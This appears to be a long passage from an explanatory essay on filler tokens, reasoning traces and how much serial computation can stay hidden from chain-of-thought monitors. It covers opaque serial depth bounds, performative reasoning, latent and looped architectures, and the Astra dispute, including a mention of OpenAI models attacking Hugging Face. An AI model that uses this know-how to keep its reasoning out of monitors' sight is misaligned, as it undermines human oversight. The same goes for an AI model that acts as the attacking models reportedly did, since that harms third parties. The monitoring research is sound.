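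An active control doesn't guarantee equal expectations either, as Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*. Many experiments had found that action video games improved vision and attention more than slower games did. When Boot and colleagues showed people clips of the games and descriptions of the tests, people expected much the same pattern of benefits as the experiments had found. The paper recommends measuring expectations and checking that they are similar in both groups. For a ritual, researchers could ask each participant before the task how much they expect it to help.

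These controls correspond roughly to the ones for models:

| Control in people | Nearest control in a model |
|---|---|
| The same acts under a different name | The same filler with a different description |
| Other acts of equal length and effort | Other filler with the same number of tokens |
| A sham without the supposedly active part | Filler that cannot draw on the question |
| A quiet wait of equal length | None |

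People are also harder to test because they remember the question and get tired. A model can answer the same question with and without filler and retain nothing from the first attempt. With people, researchers have to use different questions or different people for each condition, so they need larger samples to detect an equally small effect.

### Time for a person, positions for a model

The last row of the table has no equivalent because waiting affects people and models differently. A driver who waits two seconds before pressing a button keeps thinking. The driver can notice the signal, remember its rule, and then realise that the rule does not apply today. Each thought can build on the one before, so even an empty pause allows more serial computation. Any experiment on a ritual therefore needs a group that waits for as long as the ritual takes.

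A model gains nothing from a two-second wait. Fixed filler tokens give it more positions but no extra serial steps. A fair control therefore has to match the number of tokens, regardless of how long they take to process.

Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, made filler behave more like time. They gave a 32-layer Qwen model a second residual stream that passes from each token to the next. If B₀(t) is this stream at the start of token t and B_L(t−1) is the same stream after the last layer of the previous token, then

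B₀(t) = φ(B_L(t−1))

where φ rescales the vector. The first layer at each dot can now use what the last layer worked out at the previous dot, so every dot can add a serial step.

Cai and colleagues trained this modified model and a standard version on worked solutions in which filler replaced 25 to 90% of the reasoning. They then made both models answer immediately after the filler. On GSM8K, the modified model's accuracy rose from 21% with no filler to 40% with 1,024 filler tokens. Across six benchmarks combined, it gained 10 points, while the standard model lost about two. Setting the carried stream to zero at the filler positions eliminated the modified model's gain.

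The standard version was a hybrid model, but its recurrent layers were not enough for it to benefit from the filler. The modified model gained nothing from the first 16 tokens, and most of its improvement came between 64 and 1,024 tokens. By contrast, Opus 4.5 got more than half of its largest gain on competition problems from counting to 30. This difference is consistent with the modified model using the filler for a long series of steps, but the models and tasks differed too much for a firm conclusion, and the filler experiment used only one training run.

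Filler also affects memory differently in people. A person finds it harder to remember other words while repeating a meaningless word, such as "the". Psychologists call this articulatory suppression, because the speech prevents people from silently rehearsing the words they want to remember.

In *Word Length and the Structure of Short-Term Memory*, Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan (1975) asked people to remember short lists of words. People recalled short words better than long ones, probably because they could rehearse more in the same time. In one experiment, people had to keep saying something irrelevant while they read the list. They remembered less, and short words lost their advantage. The loss of that advantage suggests that the irrelevant speech blocked rehearsal in particular, since a general distraction would not obviously affect short words more.

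In *The Role of Inner Speech in Task Switching*, Emerson and Miyake (2003) had people alternate between types of arithmetic problem while either repeating irrelevant speech or, as an active control, tapping a foot. The speech made switching much slower, while tapping had little effect, so having a second task does not by itself explain the slowdown.

A person who said "pause" a hundred times after hearing a multiplication problem would probably forget the numbers. A language model doesn't have to rehearse the problem, because the KV cache keeps it unchanged, so repeating "pause" can help Opus 4.5. Very long filler can still reduce a model's accuracy.

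Counting to ten before a speech may make it harder to rehearse the opening line, but it may also help an anxious speaker by making it harder to dwell on a worry. Boyer and Liénard's account of ritual depends on the second effect. To test it, researchers would have to measure memory and anxiety in the same experiment, and compare counting aloud with tapping at the same pace and with waiting silently for the same length of time.

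## Which parts of a reasoning trace do work and which are habit

Researchers chose most of the meaningless text discussed so far, but models also write a lot of text that may not help them reach an answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their traces contain hesitations such as "hmm", repeated checks, and sometimes unreadable passages.

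Like filler, this text can help by adding positions or by acting as a cue that changes what the model writes next. It can also help if later steps use the information in it. Or it may do nothing for the answer and persist as a habit, and an experiment on pigeons suggests how that could happen.

### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described hungry pigeons that received food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a habit clear enough for two observers to agree on how often it occurred. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage.

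Skinner argued that each bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food appeared. That made food more likely to arrive during the same action again, which strengthened the habit further. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) call this a positive feedback loop. After the food stopped, one bird that had learned to hop from side to side did so more than 10,000 times before the habit almost disappeared.

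Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure in *The "Superstition" Experiment* and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Just after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. As the next feeding approached, all four birds that were fed regardless of their behaviour eventually came to peck at the wall where the food appeared.

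The regular feeding probably brought out the pecking, since pigeons naturally peck at food. Coincidence does not explain it. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, so they were usually doing this when food arrived. By Skinner's account, that habit should have grown stronger, but it suddenly gave way to pecking. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions and had not pecked in any earlier session.

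Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, says this directly contradicts Skinner's account and notes that Skinner omitted basic details such as the number of sessions. Four birds is a small sample, though, and Staddon and Simmelhag acknowledge that other laboratories had seen habits besides pecking persist. Skinner later wrote that he was "quite sure" of his observation and had often repeated it in lectures, according to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*.

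A useless habit can therefore start by coincidence or from an existing tendency that the situation brings out, and either could happen in a language model.

### How training gives credit to tokens

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several traces for each question, and a program checks only the final answers. In a simple policy gradient method, the change to the model's weights after one trace is proportional to

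A × Σ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the token at step t, and the sum covers every token in the trace. The gradient ∇ log p points towards weights that make that token more likely. A is the advantage, which is the trace's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of all the traces for that question. Every token in a trace has the same advantage, so training encourages an idle "hmm" in a correct trace along with the step that solved the problem.

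Suppose the model writes "hmm" at a certain point with probability p, and that the word has no effect on the rest of the trace. Let θ be the internal score that sets this probability, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p if the model writes "hmm" and −p if it doesn't. The advantage is unrelated to this choice, so the average push on θ is proportional to

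p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) = 0

On average, training doesn't change how often a useless token appears. But each update uses a limited number of traces, so chance can make the token more or less common. Suppose p is 0.5 and the model writes four traces, two right (A = 0.5) and two wrong (A = −0.5). If "hmm" appears in two of the four, there is a one in six chance that both are right, which raises θ, and the same chance that both are wrong, which lowers θ by the same amount. Otherwise, one is right and the other is wrong, and their effects on θ cancel out.

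A series of such accidents can make a useless token common. Updates shrink as p approaches 0 or 1, so the token can then stay common for a long time, and the reward does nothing to remove it.

In Skinner's feedback loop, a frequent movement coincides with food more often, which strengthens it. Training differs because a frequent token appears in more wrong traces as well as more correct ones, and the wrong ones make it less likely, so its frequency drifts in no preferred direction. A token can become steadily more common if it changes what follows. For example, if the model is more likely to check its work after "hmm", training will make the word more common even though the improvement comes from the check.

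The comparison with pigeons is only an analogy. To test it, researchers would have to follow a token they knew to be useless through many training runs and see whether it became common in some and rare in others. The closest evidence is that Qwen3-235B came to prefer certain filler words in Baherwani and colleagues' training experiment, even though the words did not make its answers more accurate.

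That preference could also be an existing tendency, like the pigeons' pecking. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) cites work suggesting that words such as "wait" are patterns models already have before reinforcement learning, and that the training only activates them.

### "Wait" and "hmm"

Adding a single word can make a model reconsider its answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. They then lengthened its traces with a method they call budget forcing. When the model tried to stop reasoning, they blocked the marker that ends the trace and added "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question and counted three.

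Repeating this raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried blocking the end of the trace twice and adding different words, or no word at all:

| What they added | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the model could stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
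| No word, but the model had to continue | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Making the model continue without adding a word lowered two of the three scores, so the extra length did not help by itself. With any of the words added, the scores were about the same as at the start or slightly higher. "Wait" did best on AIME, but only by one problem. The words seem to prompt the model to check its work or try another approach.

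The benefit of adding "Wait" is also unreliable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the model's performance rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. It attributes most, and possibly all, of the link between longer reasoning and higher accuracy to the runs in which Muennighoff and colleagues cut traces short. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed token limit. Adding "Wait" made a trained model write more but did not restore the usual gain from longer reasoning.

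Some evidence suggests that the model's internal state is unusually informative about the correct answer when it writes such words. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, recorded the last layer's vector at each step of a trace and compared it with the model's vector for the correct answer. They wanted to measure the mutual information between the two, which is how much you learn about one from knowing the other. Mutual information is hard to calculate for long vectors, so they used another measure of statistical dependence instead.

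The measure jumped at only 0.5% to 5% of steps, depending on the model. When Qian and colleagues converted the vectors at these peaks into tokens, they often got "So", "Hmm" or "Wait", but they also got ordinary words such as "The" and "To". Each vector comes from the forward pass that produces the word, before the model has read that word back, so the word cannot be the source of the information in the vector.

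Qian and colleagues then stopped models from writing these words, and accuracy on math problems fell. Banning the same number of other tokens had little effect. The comparison may be uneven, because banning a common word such as "So" changes more of the text than banning a rare one.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, found almost the opposite. They banned "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "maybe" and about a dozen similar words in all their spellings. For comparison, they also used a prompt meant to make the models skip reasoning altogether. The results on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs, were:

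| Model | Normal | Words banned | Prompted to skip reasoning | Change in length with words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | 40.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | 31.3% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 20.0% | −14% |

These models needed their reasoning but not the banned words or the text those words would have led to. However, the ban lowered one model's accuracy from 34.8% to 27.5% on a difficult set of questions about images.

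The type of training may explain much of the disagreement. The models in the table learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while most of those Qian and colleagues studied were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating traces from another model. When Wang and colleagues applied their ban to three distilled Qwen3 models, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points on AIME 2024 and more than twelve on AIME 2025. Distilled models may depend more on the exact form of the traces they copied. But these three were also smaller than the Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning, so size could be part of the reason.

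A model can also still do what a banned word usually leads to. Qian and colleagues noticed that a model prevented from writing "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, and accuracy could then improve slightly. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B normally derived essentially the same algebra five times. With the ban, it still rejected a false solution and checked its final answer, but only once.

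Some uses of "wait" start a useful check, while others start a check that only confirms what the model has already established. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models tend to give "wait" a lower probability when it begins a redundant check. Blocking only the low-probability uses shortened the traces and maintained accuracy.

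### Traces that belong to another problem

If a trace works through its content, a model should do badly when its training traces have nothing to do with the questions. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a record of how a standard search algorithm called A* found it. A* repeatedly explores the cell n with the lowest value of

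f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. The rules are exact, so a program can replay a trace and detect any invalid step, such as exploring a wall.

Other models trained on the same mazes and paths, but with the traces swapped between mazes. The table shows how often each model found a correct path:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
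|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Cave-like | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces did better in nearly every comparison, although none of their correct answers followed a trace that was valid for the maze. The other models could also answer correctly after an invalid trace. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 51.8% of one model's correct answers followed a valid trace.

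Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths rather than valid traces. For the model trained on correct traces from mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy on the same kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a trace that followed the rules of A* fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The swapped traces record searches of the wrong mazes, but their length may still have helped by giving the model many extra positions where it can work on the right one. The traces may also have helped during training by teaching the model what mazes and searches are generally like. Training another model with fixed filler of the same length would help separate these explanations.

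Another result suggests why swapped traces could even be better than correct ones. In a smaller training set, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, and swapping most or all of them raised it again. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model may learn to rely on its trace if the trace is always relevant, and to ignore it if it never is, but if only some traces are relevant, either strategy is risky. A model that relies on its trace can also be misled by mistakes it makes there.

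Trace length was also an unreliable measure of problem difficulty. The model trained on mazes without loops usually wrote longer traces for harder mazes of that kind (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on mazes with randomly placed walls, the correlation was only 0.02. The longer traces were probably a pattern learned from the training data rather than extra effort on harder problems.

Despite these results, content can still matter in ordinary reasoning models. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on the maze traces gave broadly similar results, but that model was still learning from swapped traces. A model that has learned from relevant reasoning can depend on it heavily. In the image-question experiment described earlier, replacing one such model's reasoning with reasoning from misleading inputs halved its accuracy.

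### Unreadable passages

Some models trained by reinforcement learning write reasoning that people cannot follow. A comment on the LessWrong post *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private code, because such a code probably wouldn't repeat a word, and suggests that o3's writing drifted because nothing in training kept it readable.

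*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared 14 reasoning models. Many, though not the Claude models, wrote partly unreadable reasoning followed by a clear answer, especially on harder questions. When the models had to answer using only the readable parts of their traces, accuracy fell by 53%. But when a model answered the same question many times, the answers that followed more readable traces were neither more nor less accurate than the others.

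The large drop in accuracy shows that the readable parts were not enough by themselves. It does not show that the unreadable words carried information, because removing them also removes positions and leaves gaps unlike anything in training. Researchers could test this by replacing the unreadable passages with equally long ones from a different question. If accuracy recovered, the missing positions or the gaps would explain the drop, and if it stayed low, the loss of the original content would be a more likely explanation.

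Text in a reasoning trace can help the model without making sense to a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens store the state of a computation between forward passes, and that this state may differ from what the words mean in English. An unreadable passage could therefore hold useful intermediate results, and most of a fluent passage could be habit.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

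A trace can be readable and correct yet contribute nothing, if the model would have given the same answer without it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large open-weight reasoning models. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final choice on a multiple-choice question by three methods:

- A trained probe predicted the choice from the model's internal vectors.
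- Forced answering cut the trace short and made the model answer at once.
- A monitor, another language model, read the trace so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning performative because the model keeps writing as if it had not yet reached an answer.

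For example, one question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before DeepSeek-R1 wrote any reasoning, the probe gave more than 90% probability to the option the model eventually chose. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction hardly changed.

On GPQA Diamond, which has much harder science questions, all three methods instead started close to chance and improved together as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues measured performative reasoning by how differently the probe's accuracy and the monitor's rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller contrast between the two benchmarks.

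On the harder questions, the content of the written steps probably helped the model reach its answer, as it would if the model needed to record one result before computing the next. The probe shows only when the answer becomes predictable, so it can't rule out that the extra token positions also helped. On many of the easier questions, the trace contributed little to the choice of answer, whether through its content or the extra positions. Rewarding correct answers does not discourage this extra text, because the text doesn't change the answer.

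Boppana and colleagues also examined apparent changes of mind, such as "wait" followed by a correction. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These traces had 2.0 apparent changes of mind per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such changes mostly reflect real uncertainty. That seems right as a tendency, but some of those in the confident traces were probably habit.

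Written changes of mind did not reliably coincide with internal ones. Shortly after the probe's prediction shifted, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write that it was reconsidering on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come first, so it may act as a cue that prompts the model to reconsider.

If the rest of a trace is unnecessary, stopping early should do little harm. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe was confident enough, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% confidence threshold cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, an 80% threshold cut token use by half and also kept 97%. The small losses suggest that, for a few questions, the later reasoning would have corrected a confident mistake.

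## How much serial computation can stay out of the text

DeepSeek-R1 could often work out the answer to an easy question before it wrote any reasoning, but no transformer can do this for every problem. When a problem needs more dependent steps than fit into one forward pass, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. The chance that someone monitoring the model will see part of this work depends on how much serial computation the model can do between one readable token and the next.

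Counting layers gives a rough answer, but layers differ from model to model, and people can disagree about what counts as one. For example, most models rescale each vector several times per layer, and it isn't obvious whether each rescaling should count as a separate layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting simple operations instead, and they call the result opaque serial depth.

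### Counting operations between readable tokens

The measure treats a network as a circuit like the Boolean circuits of complexity theory, except that its wires carry numbers instead of bits. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as a square root to one number. Each gate counts as one serial step. Because a gate can add only two numbers, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n serial steps.

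A circuit's depth is again the length of its longest path, and the depth of a function f is

depth(f) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f

The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the number of weights in the network. Without this limit, a circuit could look up the answer to any input in a huge table, so even the hardest problem would have a small depth.

The next step is to mark the points in the circuit that people can read. In an ordinary language model these are the tokens, including those in the chain of thought. If fᵤ is the function that computes readable point u from the readable points before it, then

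opaque serial depth = the largest depth(fᵤ) over all readable points u

The count of opaque serial steps restarts at every written token, so a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning has the same opaque serial depth as a single forward pass at that context length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation using a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

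| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |

The total is 9. The four neurons in a layer work in parallel, so their steps count only once. Doubling each hidden layer to eight neurons would add one step to each of the two sums and bring the total to 11.

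This figure is an upper bound. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives a bound, including the network itself.

### The bounds for Gemma 3

Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the calculation, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each position can draw only on the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. The other four can draw on the whole context of T tokens. They take 151 + 2 log₂ T steps each, because attention adds up T numbers twice, once for the softmax and once for the weighted values. Turning tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end takes another 48 steps. The total is

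22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4370 + 8 log₂ T

With 1,024 tokens of context, log₂ T is 10 and the bound is 4,450. With 2,048 tokens, the bound is 4,458. Adding about a thousand dots would double the number of positions but raise the bound by only eight steps, or less than 0.2%. This quantifies the earlier argument that filler adds columns to the grid but no rows.

At their maximum context lengths, the four models have these bounds:

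| Model | Layers | Maximum context | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | About 32,000 tokens | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | About 128,000 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | About 128,000 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | About 128,000 | 11,662 |

The largest model has roughly 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Much of the extra size goes into wider layers, which add little to depth.

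Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates such bounds in seconds. Its figures are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand, because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the program gave 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They suggest mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower, but the comparison is weak because their example had only 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from the same program for the newer Gemma 4 family, with a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the 31-billion-weight standard one.

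### What happens if people can't read the tokens

All these figures assume that people can understand what the model writes. If they can't, the count carries over from each token to the next. Suppose Gemma 3 1B writes 1,000 tokens of unreadable reasoning within a context of 2,048 tokens. Each token can depend on the one before, so the bound rises from 4,458 to almost 4.5 million, even though the network and its weights are the same.

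Someone therefore has to decide what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no precise definition exists. They suggest testing whether people, or other models standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. They also suggest looking at how developers trained the model. Pretraining on human writing encourages a model to use words roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever text leads to a correct answer, so the model may start using words in unusual senses. They think pretraining still has the stronger influence, but that this could change if developers greatly scale up reinforcement learning.

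Another check is to paraphrase the model's reasoning. If the model then does worse, it may have been relying on something in the original wording that readers can't see. But unfamiliar wording alone can also disrupt a model.

### A version that developers can calculate in advance

A developer choosing between two designs can't read the reasoning of a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore propose a test of readability that doesn't depend on how the finished model writes. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point in the computation as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

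- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few markers with a clear purpose, such as the end of a text.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat these tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.

They call such points natural-language-rooted, and the longest computation between them NLS depth. The conditions also imply that no gradient may pass back through the token during training. Ordinary models meet this requirement because they pick one token at a time, and a gradient cannot pass through that choice. If it could, training would adjust the output to be more useful to the next layer, regardless of what the words mean to people.

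Ordinary post-training does not affect NLS depth, whether it is fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, penalties for long reasoning or imitation of another model's traces. Even o3's "disclaim disclaim" passages would count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how legible a model's reasoning will be, and it is hard to say how much reinforcement learning is too much. A rule that required legible text might also encourage companies to train their models to write tidy English, whether or not it reflected their reasoning.

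A model's reasoning could become useless to a monitor while its NLS depth stayed the same, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability. NLS depth is mainly useful for distinguishing models that reason in text from designs that reason in vectors.

They also use more powerful gates, each of which can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers. One gate can multiply two inputs by their weights, add the results and apply ReLU, which would take three steps in the original measure. With these gates and some other shortcuts, the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Figures calculated under different rules are therefore not comparable. For a standard transformer, the new measure is roughly

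NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each vector, S is the number of tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed result.

NLS depth has grown slowly among open-weight models, roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If this pattern and the growth in training compute both continue, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years. Among open-weight models that reason in text, they found none with an NLS depth above 17,000.

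### Designs that could hide longer computations

Changing the design of a model can increase depth much faster than making it larger. In the following table, D is the length of each vector, and the formulas leave out constant factors:

| Design | How the bound grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that loops through all its layers R times | R × L × (log T + log D) |
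| Continuous latent reasoning with C steps | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion, if people can read each draft | L × (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion with K steps, if they can't | K × L × (log T + log D) |

In a recurrent layer, information can pass through every token in turn, so T appears outside the logarithm in the bound. But this bound can be much too high. Sheffield and colleagues point out that two common kinds of recurrent layer, Mamba and DeltaNet, have equivalent parallel versions that are only moderately deeper than attention. These versions use a shortcut similar to the one in the shell game. Extra dots lengthen the path through a hybrid model as it normally runs, but a much shallower circuit may compute the same result.

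Looped transformers offer more control over depth. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model that can repeat a block of layers any number of times when it answers. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) applies the idea to existing models and points out that extra loops, unlike a longer chain of thought, take up no more memory or context. Sixty layers that run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers, so a looped model is not necessarily unusually deep, but a developer can later add loops without adding weights.

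The serial depth of a looped model also depends on how it stores its keys and values. Normally, each loop reads from the same loop at earlier positions, so information never moves back to an earlier loop. Geiping and colleagues also proposed a version in which different loops share one cache, and MBaert (2026) discussed the consequences in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*. If the first loop at one token can read what the last loop computed at the previous token, the longest serial path grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a row of dots could add serial steps.

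In continuous latent reasoning, the model writes no tokens between steps. COCONUT, for example, feeds the vector from its last layer back into its first, so 1,000 steps of reasoning are 1,000 times as deep as one forward pass. Under the Redwood rules, depth adds up the same way for a model that reasons in invented tokens, because pretraining never gave those tokens a meaning.

The two research groups disagree about an intermediate case, in which a model feeds back a weighted average of several possible words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count this average as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens, the model has had no special training, and earlier research found that only a few of the possible words matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such averages never appear in pretraining.

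Readable text does not reduce the depth if an unreadable path runs alongside it. The Qwen model that Cai and colleagues modified still writes normal tokens, but its temporal residual makes its depth grow with the length of the text. Stored memories can have a similar effect. If a model saves vectors after one conversation, reads them in the next and then saves new ones, the number of layers and tokens does not limit the total depth.

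### DiffusionGemma as a test case

The choice of what to count as readable makes a particularly large difference for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in 2026. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 passes. Between passes it keeps a draft of the text and an extra vector for each position,

s = Σ p(w) × e(w)

where p(w) is the probability the model currently gives to token w, and e(w) is that token's vector. People can read the draft, but not the extra vectors.

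Engels and colleagues calculated the model's depth with and without the assumption that people can read everything the model passes from one step to the next:

| Model | Bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, the corresponding standard model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable between passes | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable between passes | 608,016 | 28.6 |

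The last figure is for the worst case of 48 passes. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the computation about a third as deep.

To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, they removed most of the information from the extra vectors. At each position, they kept the probabilities of tokens above 3% and made all the others equal. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. A few tokens per position therefore carry nearly all the information the model needs for these tasks.

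In answers to 800 real user prompts, more than 85% of those words matched or resembled a word at or near the same place in the finished text, even in the first passes. Most of what DiffusionGemma passes along seems to be a guess at its final wording.

In one exception, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" instead of any final digit 3. It sometimes put the 3 in its draft, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it. This step is visible in the drafts but not in the finished answer.

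This is good evidence that people can read most of the states in this model, but it doesn't show that they could in every text diffusion model. Engels and colleagues caution that more reinforcement learning or different training could make the vectors harder to interpret. Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as having high NLS depth, because pretraining gave the extra vectors no clear meaning to people. They doubt that methods for interpreting such vectors will keep up as models grow.

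### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026 these questions became a public argument about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before the model's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved it but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts that an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping. A Chinese account of The Information's report, 董静 (Dong Jing), *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, adds that OpenAI was limiting the number of loops to keep the chain of thought visible.

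Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, who ran many of the filler experiments and co-authored the Redwood measure, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

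OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours. In a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he blamed "confused reporting" and said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about the architecture later. He also expected this monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models.

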